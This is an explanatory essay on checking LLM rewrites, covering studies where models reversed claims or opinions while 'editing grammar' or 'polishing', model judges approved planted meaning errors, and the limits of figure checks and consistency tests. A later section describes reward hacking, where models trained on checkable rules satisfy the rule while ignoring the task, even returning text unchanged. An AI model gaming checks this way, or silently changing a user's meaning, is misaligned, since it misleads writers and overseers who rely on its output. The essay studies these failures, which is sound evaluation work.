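Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021 and revised after receiving an expert's comments. Three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) then revised the students' first drafts with the same comments, under five instructions. One instruction was to correct the grammar without changing the content.

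One student wrote that the cars' advantages did not outweigh their disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude's grammar edit changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. The edit dropped the "perhaps" but kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, even though the new comparison supports the opposite. Because the passage has no numerals, a numerical check would miss the error.

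To measure such changes across all the essays, Abdulhai and colleagues used an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content should get similar lists. If u and v are the lists for two drafts, the usual measure of their similarity is

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The researchers reduced the lists to the two directions in which the essays varied most, then drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were longer and mostly pointed the same way, and the shifts were still large when the instruction was to correct the grammar or make minimal edits.

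Long arrows show that the texts changed, but not that their claims did. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. Either a more formal style or a new argument can change a text's embedding, so the two directions in the plot may largely reflect style. The researchers repeated the analysis with other embedding models, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

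Embeddings can also miss a change in how strongly a text states its claims. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had models rewrite scientific papers to sound more or less confident, and the similarity scores stayed close to 1. That suited the experiment, which aimed to leave the science unchanged, but an editor couldn't tell from a high score whether "may" had become "does".

The expert's comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning, so a model that received them along with an instruction to correct the grammar had some reason to alter the argument. The comments can't account for every change, because emotional language changed more when the models worked without them. The selected examples show that a grammar edit can reverse a point, but the plots don't show how many of the 86 essays this happened to.

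### Polished posts that change sides

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues from the Hasso Plattner Institute and the University of Oxford counted how often rewriting reversed an opinion. They had nine models rewrite Twitter posts on six contested topics. The requests were to improve a post, polish it or make it more engaging, and a standing instruction told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. In a second task, the models wrote new posts from arguments on eight topics, one of which was also in the first set.

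One Twitter post asked whether the country was desperate enough to consider "a 60+ woman as president". Qwen3-32B changed this to "A 60+ woman leading the nation isn't a crisis". The rewrite keeps the 60, which still refers to the candidate's age, but the writer now supports her.

The researchers scored every post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) with five classifiers. Each classifier compared the post's embedding with the average embeddings of posts that people had labelled as for or against. This post's score rose from 0.035 to 0.985. The table shows the percentage of rewrites whose scores crossed the midpoint for two of the nine models, Google's small open Gemma 3 12B and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Luna.

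| Topic | Gemma, against to in favour | Gemma, in favour to against | Luna, against to in favour | Luna, in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Abortion | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Each of the nine models turned between 17% and 61% of the posts against feminism into posts in favour of it. In one obvious reversal on another topic, a post mocked a warning about cracking ice with the hashtag "#climatechangehoax", and the model treated the sarcasm as sincere and replaced the hashtag with "#ClimateAction".

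The rates depend on the classifiers, which correctly labelled about 82% of the original posts on feminism and 92% of those on climate change. Tsirtsis and colleagues used only originals that the classifiers had scored correctly, but nobody checked the rewrites by hand. Tone may also have affected the scores. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* lists shouting, profanity and repeated punctuation among the things a polisher removes. If hostile posts are more often against feminism, a classifier could score a politer version as more favourable even though the opinion is the same.

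A writer would probably notice a complete reversal before posting, but smaller shifts are easier to miss. When the researchers left out the reversals, Gemma still moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against".

### Whether a model judge notices

Checking the figures doesn't catch such changes, so people often ask another model whether a rewrite kept the meaning. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested how well this works by planting one error in each of 80 passages. Forty of the errors changed how possible or necessary something was said to be, 29 changed a frequency or quantity word, and 11 changed a statement's precision. In one passage, "roughly 1.5 percent" became "exactly 1.5 percent", which keeps the number but rules out a true value of 1.49.

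Each judge saw the source and the altered passage under three conditions:

1. The planted error was the only change.
2. A model had also reworded the rest of the passage, but kept the sentence with the error word for word.
3. The passage was the same as in the second condition, but the prompt included a checklist that mentioned qualifications, frequency, scope and cause.

The judge should have rejected the passage every time. The table shows how often it approved one.

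| Judge | Error alone | Error in a rewrite | Rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Among passages with a valid answer in both conditions, rewording the surrounding text raised wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. No judge approved an error on its own but rejected it in the rewrite. DeepSeek mentioned one change, from "often" to "always", but approved the passage because it considered the change minor. The judges could usually recognise the errors, but didn't treat them as important when asked a general question about meaning.

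The checklist helped a lot, but the experiment doesn't show how many good rewrites a model using it would reject. The only harmless change tested was an added heading, which GLM rejected in 8 of 77 cases when it had the checklist. Five of the eight planned comparisons also missed the standards Kaliutau had set for missing answers or for these harmless changes. The missing answers could not have changed the direction of any result.

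Because the errors were planted, the approval rates don't show how often models make such errors themselves. In a side result, a reviewer who read 24 of the rewrites found a possible further change of meaning in 20, although the rewriting model had instructions to keep every fact and qualification. This is only a rough indication of the rate, because it comes from one reviewer's reading of one model's work.

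### Whether wrong figures and changed meanings occur together

These studies measured changes of meaning without counting wrong figures in the same texts. Separate rates can't show whether the two tend to occur in the same rewrites. If 10% of rewrites have a wrong figure and 40% have a changed meaning, all of the rewrites with a wrong figure could also have a changed meaning, or none of them could.

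To find out, researchers would have to check every rewrite for both and count four groups:

| | Meaning kept | Meaning changed |
|---|---|---|
| Figures kept | a | b |
| Figures changed | c | d |

Wrong figures and changed meanings are related if the share of rewrites with a changed meaning differs between those with wrong figures, d/(c + d), and those with correct ones, b/(a + b). Whoever judges the meaning would have to ignore the figures, because otherwise a change from 12.5% to 15% would count as both kinds of error and create a link between them.

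No published study appears to report these four counts for restyled text. *Paper Pilot* (2026) comes closest. In its preliminary test, two models had to make synthetic paragraphs of cautious scientific writing "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". A program compared each revision with the original and counted new numbers, new superlatives or comparisons, and lost expressions of doubt.

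All 45 revisions contained at least one of these faults. The word "compelling" encourages stronger claims, so the prompt asked for more than a change of style. When the prompt included rules against such changes, the models still removed expressions of doubt 29 times in one case and 11 in the other. They added no numbers or comparisons, so a search for added figures would have missed all of these removals. The published totals don't show whether revisions with new numbers also lost more caution than the rest.

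Nakajima and Mizuno measured numeral retention and embedding similarity for each of their 91,953 rewritten abstracts, but published the two separately. Muse-Glimmer had the highest average numeral retention and tied for the highest average similarity. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest average retention, while GPT-5 had the lowest average similarity. Because these are averages for whole models, they don't show whether the same abstracts scored low on both measures.

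The data would allow a correlation across individual abstracts, but similarity is a poor measure of whether the meaning is correct. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) is a better model for the missing study. It tests how language models rewrite clinical notes, including in plain language for patients, and records whether each finding is kept and, if so, whether the rewrite expresses the same degree of uncertainty. Also comparing the numerals in each note and its rewrite would give all four counts.

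## What a passed check says about the rest of the output

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 restyled leaflets. A program can compare all their figures with the sources in seconds, but a specialist would need weeks to read every leaflet. If a leaflet passes the check, its figures are probably right. Passing is also a reason to trust the wording if wrong figures and wrong wording tend to occur together, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do.

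### Why invariants make a good anchor

Comparing the output's figures with the source's takes little effort and needs no reference answer. There are many good ways to write a friendlier leaflet, but every version should keep the source's figures.

Another advantage of using a program to compare figures, such as 12.5% and 15%, is that the result is the same however smooth the sentence is. Kaliutau's model judges, by contrast, approved more errors when the text around them had also changed. Qian and Ge (2026) likewise warn in *From Output Quality to Auditability* that poorly calibrated model judges reward persuasive falsehoods. If a language model extracts the figures for the program, however, the wording may still cause errors at that step.

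### Testing relations when the right answer is unknown

Software testers faced a similar problem long before language models. They usually need an oracle, which is a way to tell whether a program's output is correct. But for a route planner with thousands of roads, there may be no practical way to confirm that a route is the shortest.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed testing the relations between outputs instead. If every road has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the shortest route passes through C, the distances from A to C and from C to B must add up to the total. A route planner that breaks either rule has a fault, which the tester can detect without knowing the right distance.

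Chen and colleagues were especially interested in faults that a correct answer can hide. In one of their examples, a program searches the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly reports that 25 is in sixth place. But whenever it moves to the upper half of a list, it skips one entry too many, so it can't find 18 or 40. They recommend searching for the neighbouring entries after each successful search.

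The method became popular because one rule can test any number of inputs. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) calls this the method's main economic advantage and lists Meta, NASA and Google among the organizations that use it. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, says the method suits language models because their correct output is often unknown, ambiguous or too expensive to obtain.

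The figure check closely resembles metamorphic testing, but it compares an output with its source. A more typical metamorphic test would ask for a friendly leaflet and a formal one, then compare their figures. That would be weaker, because both leaflets could contain the same wrong figure.

### Checking models that outperform their evaluators

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to models whose decisions people aren't skilled enough to judge. Let m be the model. A consistency rule has the form

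P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(m(x₁), m(x₂), …)

where P is a relation between inputs and Q is a relation that the correct answers to those inputs must satisfy. If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, although the rule can't show which.

Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board changes nothing, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. An amateur can see that at least one of the two ratings for each of those positions must be wrong, even without knowing the right rating.

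They also tested language models on forecasts and legal decisions. GPT-4's answers to differently worded versions of the same forecasting question differed by more than 20 percentage points in 12.5% of cases. For 78 of 1,560 defendants, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail but would have granted it if their criminal records had been worse.

All of these are failures, and a failed check is strong evidence of a fault. Fluri and colleagues explicitly warn against treating a pass as evidence that a model has no faults, because simple checks can miss some.

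A later study, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), did find a link between consistency and accuracy. The researchers tested a range of forecasting systems against ten rules, including that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening must add up to 1. They compared each system's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, on questions whose answers were known.

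Systems that were less consistent overall tended to be less accurate, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. The rule about conditional probabilities tracked accuracy best, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.92. The adding-up rule ranged from −0.36 to 0.67, so an equally reasonable check may be a poor guide to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues point out that stronger models tend to be better at both, which explains part of the link. Each data point is a whole system, so the correlations help in choosing between forecasters but don't show whether a system's consistent forecasts are more likely to be right than its inconsistent ones.

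### How much a pass should change someone's mind

The value of a pass depends on how often sound outputs pass the check and how often flawed ones do. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 leaflets are sound and 200 have a serious flaw of some kind. Suppose also that the figure check passes 98% of the sound leaflets (the other 2% are false alarms) and 85% of the flawed ones.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
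| Sound | 784 | 16 | 800 |
| Flawed | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| All | 954 | 46 | 1,000 |

Of the 954 leaflets that pass, 784 are sound, so a pass raises the hospital's confidence that a leaflet is sound from 80% to 82%. Of the 46 that fail, 16 are sound, so a failure lowers it to 35%.

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(result | sound) / P(result | flawed)

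The odds before the check are 800 to 200, or 4. A pass multiplies them by 0.98/0.85, or about 1.15, which barely changes them. A failure multiplies them by 0.02/0.15, or about 0.13.

How much confidence a pass justifies depends mainly on the share of flawed leaflets that pass. Eliminating every false alarm would raise that confidence only from 82.2% to 82.5%. The next table varies the share of flawed leaflets that pass and keeps everything else the same.

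| Flawed leaflets that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 80% | 80% |
| 85% | 82% | 35% |
| 60% | 87% | 17% |
| 40% | 91% | 12% |
| 10% | 98% | 8% |

False alarms matter more for interpreting a failure. If 10% of the sound leaflets failed instead of 2%, 80 sound leaflets and 30 flawed ones would fail, so 73% of the failed leaflets would be sound.

Many flawed leaflets can pass a check of the figures because their flaws are in the wording. If wording flaws are equally common in leaflets with right and wrong figures, passing the check doesn't change how likely a leaflet is to have them.

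The rise from 80% to 82% may have nothing to do with the wording, because a leaflet with a wrong figure also counts as flawed. Suppose a wrong figure is the only flaw in each of the 30 flawed leaflets that fail the check. Then the wording is sound in 830 of the 1,000 leaflets (83%) and in 784 of the 954 that pass (82%). The check would have removed 30 flawed leaflets, but the hospital would have no new reason to trust the wording of the others.

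### A large test in which passing meant little

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) tested a similar question in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, none of them current. A typical test changes a text in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, such as by paraphrasing it, and checks whether the model gives the same answer. They also had the correct answer to each original question, so they could measure how often a model passed the test with a wrong answer.

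About 53% of the tests passed with a correct original answer, and 27% passed with a wrong one. About 11% failed with a correct original answer, and 10% failed with a wrong one. The original answer was therefore correct in about 66% of passes and about 52% of failures, compared with about 63% of all tests.

Most of that small effect comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. The table shows how often the original answer was correct in each task, calculated from the rounded shares that Cho and colleagues published.

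| Task | All tests | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a text | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 82% | 82% | 81% |
| Naming the relation between two things in a text | 13% | 14% | 12% |

Within each task, the test result barely predicted whether the original answer was right. Cho and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that gets the original question wrong often gets the altered one wrong in the same way, so the two answers agree.

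The researchers inspected 937 of the test failures by hand and judged about 60% to be real faults, but the fault was often in the second answer. The tests were therefore fairly good at finding inconsistency but poor at predicting whether the original answer was accurate. A figure check could likewise be excellent at finding wrong figures and useless for predicting anything else about the output.

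### Measuring how many flawed outputs pass

The deciding number is the share of meaning-changing rewrites that still have the right figures, which is b/(b + d) in the four-way count from the previous section. To estimate it for its own leaflets, the hospital would need specialists to review a random sample, including leaflets that passed. The specialists should judge the wording with the figures hidden.

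Reviewing only the failures would be a mistake. It would reveal the 30 flawed leaflets that failed and none of the 170 that passed.

The sample has to be large because only flawed leaflets count towards the estimate. If a fifth of all leaflets are flawed, finding 100 flawed ones takes about 500 reviews, and a detection rate estimated at 85% would still have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Rare flaws make this much harder. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of 1,000 items with 20 defects. A representative sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Reviewers can include extra suspicious items, but they then have to weight the results to match the real proportions.

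Planting errors takes less work, but a planted error may be more obvious than a natural one. Qian and Ge recommend reporting the two kinds separately, so that readers don't mistake success at catching conspicuous planted errors for the ability to catch ordinary omissions.

Reviewers can also distort the estimate. *One note in three* (2026) examined suspected errors in medical consultation notes written by three AI scribes. A review panel confirmed 32% of the suspected errors in doses and measured values but only 6% of the suspected omissions. The paper's explanation is that reviewers can settle a question about a dose by looking at the text, while an omission requires them to judge what the note should have contained. The panel confirmed 37 wrong doses or values and 97 fabrications, so a check limited to numbers would have missed many of the serious errors.

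Suppose the hospital's reviewers have the same tendency and recognise all 30 flawed leaflets that failed the check but only half of the 170 that passed. The pass rate among the leaflets they know to be flawed is then 85 out of 115, or 74%, which makes the check look better than it is.

### What 60 correct figures show

Suppose the hospital picks 60 figures at random from its leaflets and finds no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it is p, and errors are independent, the probability of finding none is

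(1 − p)⁶⁰

If the error rate were 5%, a sample would contain no errors about 4.6% of the time, and a higher rate would make that even less likely. The hospital can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of figures checked. This "rule of three" works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A limit of 1% requires 300 figures without an error, and a limit of 0.1% requires 3,000.

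If 5% of figures were wrong, the most the limit allows, a leaflet with six figures would still have a 26% chance of containing at least one error. The rule also assumes that the figures are independent. If the 60 figures come from ten leaflets, and a bad rewrite tends to spoil every figure in a leaflet, the hospital has in effect a sample of ten, and the limit rises to about 26%.

The result applies only to figures produced with the same model, instructions and kind of leaflet as the sample. It also covers only errors that the program can detect, so if the program compares lists of numerals, the 60 figures could include swapped percentages. It sets no limit on errors in the wording, which nobody sampled.

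A clean result can also mean that the program checked nothing. An extractor that finds no figures in a badly formatted leaflet will find no differences either. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a software release system that reported a pass for checks it had never run. This is one of nine cases in which people took a result to prove more than it did. In seven of them, a single query, command or comparison would have revealed the mistake. For the leaflets, recording how many figures the program compared would be enough to reveal it.

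### Whether fixed checks predict what people prefer

Researchers can also learn what a pass indicates about the rest of a text by checking whether texts that pass are better in general. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues studied 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including law, journalism, mathematics and software. The texts weren't rewrites, but the researchers knew how people had received each one, such as whether a news outlet had picked up a press release or a government agency had responded to a public comment.

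The researchers tried to predict these outcomes with programs, criteria that a language model could apply, and a model trained directly on the texts. Their main analysis used 940 program-based measures, but only 17 confirmed a definite property, such as whether a code change passed its tests. Another 918 measured surface features such as length. They therefore built more checks that confirm definite properties, which they call executable checks.

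The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Texts | Executable check | Share of texts it applied to | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics solutions | The final answer matches the key | 46.2% | 0.572 |
| Code changes | The tests pass | 3.7% | 0.553 |
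| Public comments on regulations | The cited laws exist and fit the rule | 11–13% | 0.44–0.50 |
| Press releases | Revenue and profit match official filings | 0.6% | 0.458 |
| Press releases | A wider set of factual checks | 21.5% | 0.465 |

Outside code and mathematics, most texts contained nothing that the checks could test. Most public comments cite no law, and most press releases contain no figure that can be checked against a filing. The tests also applied to few code changes, but programs could check whether the code was well formed in over 90% of cases.

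In law and journalism, the checks predicted people's preferences no better than chance. Low coverage explains some of this. If a check applies to a share c of the texts, separates good from bad perfectly there and gives the rest a tied score, the AUC is

1 − (1 − c)²/2

With c = 0.006, the highest possible score is only 0.506, so the comparison with official filings could hardly have beaten guessing. The wider set of checks, with 21.5% coverage, could have reached 0.69 but scored 0.465, which is better evidence that passing had little to do with success.

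But these results measure preference, which can differ from correctness. An editor may ignore a press release with perfect arithmetic because the news is dull, and an agency may reject a comment that cites the law correctly. The results are a good reason not to treat a passed check as a sign of overall quality, but they don't show whether a text with a wrong sum is more likely to contain other false statements, which is what the hospital needs to know.

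Restyling also partly avoids the coverage problem, because the source is always available for comparison. If a leaflet contains six figures, the program can check all six even if no public record mentions them, though it still has nothing to check in a leaflet without figures.

### When the check becomes a target

All these estimates assume that the model isn't being optimised to pass the check. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when people use it as a target. If training on the figure check raised the pass rate of flawed leaflets from 85% to 98%, the top row of the earlier table would apply. The hospital would get more correct percentages, but, much as with figures that software has locked, they would no longer help it judge the wording.

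AI developers already train models on rules that a program can check, such as a maximum length or a required keyword. The model writes many responses, the program rewards those that follow the rule, and training makes similar responses more likely. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that the program gives a response that ignores the user's request the same score as one that fully answers it, if both follow the rule. In restyling, a model could get a perfect score for preserving numbers by returning the text unchanged, like the image editor that does nothing.

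*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that models with this training tended to put the rule ahead of the task, while many other models did the reverse. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* found that current frontier models that followed such rules more often tended to write worse responses, as judged by three language models.

This doesn't prove that the training lowered quality, since the models differ in many other ways and the judges may have been biased. Some rules also make it harder to write well. A strict word limit can force out useful content, but keeping 12.5% in a leaflet barely restricts the writing. I therefore expect training models to keep figures intact to reduce quality less, but these studies didn't test that.

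Spangher and colleagues studied a related effect without training a model. They generated 18 responses to each of many prompts, added human-written ones, and used two models to select the best ones. One model scored texts only on stated criteria. The other had learned from people's choices and used both the text and its scores on those criteria.

The second model's top choice ranked on average at about the 70th percentile on the stated criteria. The first model's top choice was only at about the 60th percentile in the second model's ranking, where a random choice would be near the 50th. Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting by stated criteria loses qualities that people value but haven't put into words.

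The gap is modest, and the design may explain some of it, since only one of the models could see everything the other used. People didn't rate the generated texts, so we can't tell from the experiment which favourites were better. The experiment also involved choosing among finished texts, and training might have a larger or smaller effect.

Two forecasting experiments with known or checkable answers suggest that improving a model's results on one check need not improve its results on related checks. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusts a model's probabilities to fit a chosen rule. The forecasts became more consistent with that rule, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent with other rules. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large violations of the rule that the two probabilities must add up to 100% fell from 10.9%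 to 2.9% of cases, but large differences between forecasts for paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

### Hidden, varied and multiplied checks

The usual advice is to use many checks and keep some of them out of training, because one fixed check is easy to pass on its own. For example, a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes three of the ten rules used by Paleka and colleagues without knowing anything about the world. They expect that passing a wide variety of rules would be hard without a consistent picture of the world, and suggest choosing a few rules at random for each question to reduce the work.

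Testing a model on rules it hasn't trained on can reveal how narrow its skill is. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* reports that many models scored over 80% on the most popular test of checkable instructions, including very small ones with as few as two billion parameters. On a set of new rules, leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. The new rules were also meant to be harder, so overtraining on the old ones doesn't explain the whole difference.

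Choosing difficult test cases also helps. When Fluri and colleagues searched for chess positions likely to confuse Leela instead of picking them at random, they found up to nine times as many serious inconsistencies. The hospital could similarly test the model on leaflets with several similar percentages.

Adding checks can make a pass more informative. In the hospital example, suppose 98% of sound leaflets and 85% of flawed ones pass each of five checks. If the results are independent within each group, about 90% of the sound leaflets and 44% of the flawed ones pass all five. A leaflet that passes all five is 89% likely to be sound, compared with 82% after one check. However, almost 10% of the sound leaflets now fail at least one check.

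It is difficult to design checks that are independent of each other. Five ways of comparing numerals would mostly pass and fail the same leaflets, so the other four would add little to the first. Checking that the word "may" is still there would add more, because it covers a different kind of error.

Wider coverage alone doesn't guarantee that tests find more faults, either. *Silent Success* cites a study in which Inozemtseva and Holmes examined 31,000 sets of tests for five Java systems. After accounting for the number of tests in each set, they found only a low to moderate correlation between how much of the program a set ran and how many faults it detected.

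Combining programs with a model judge can make training more effective. *VerIF* (2025) used programs to check some instructions and a language model to check others, and the trained model scored 84.5, 54.0 and 72.0 on three instruction-following tests. Without the model judge, the scores were 74.7, 46.0 and 59.0. Without the programs, they were 76.2, 52.0 and 73.0, so the programs helped on two tests but not on the third. The tests don't measure other aspects of a response's quality.

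Keeping the check secret helps little when it tests figures. Any developer can guess that a restyled leaflet should keep its numbers, and a model that learns to copy them all will pass most hidden variations of the check. To learn about the wording, the hospital needs some checks that a leaflet can fail even when its figures are correct, such as a specialist's review of a random sample.

### Rejecting, ranking and tracking

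A wrong figure alone makes a leaflet unfit to publish, so the hospital can reject it without inferring anything about the rest of the text. In the example batch, rejecting all 46 failures removes 30 flawed leaflets, along with 16 false alarms. But 170 flawed leaflets remain among the 954 that passed, so the hospital shouldn't treat those as approved.

The hospital can use the same results to decide which leaflets to review first. If a specialist has time for 100 of the 1,000 leaflets, a random selection would contain about 20 flawed ones. Reading all 46 failures and a random 54 of the passes would find about 40 flawed ones. The random 54 also help the hospital estimate how many flawed leaflets pass, which it can't learn from the failures.

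Qian and Ge propose a similar order for checking research by AI agents, starting with the checks that take the least time and computing. In their made-up example, an agent reports that its method scored 58.1 and an older one 52.3. Both numbers match the records, but they come from different versions of the test data, so the claimed improvement is invalid. Comparing the labels on the two datasets reveals this in about three seconds. Repeating the experiment would take about 40 minutes of computing and only confirm the 58.1.

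Checks can also show whether a new model handles figures better than the last one. The hospital would give both models the same leaflets and instructions and count errors in their first attempts. If each model rewrites 1,000 leaflets and about 5% fail the check, a difference in failure rate of around two percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

Research on consistency gives some support for using such scores to compare whole models. Fluri and colleagues found that letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced its inconsistencies by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

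That relationship can break down once developers optimise for the check. Jarmak illustrates this with a curve in which the measured score keeps rising after independently judged quality has peaked. A hospital that changes models every few months would therefore need specialists to review a new random sample each time, because the share of flawed leaflets that pass may be quite different under the new model.
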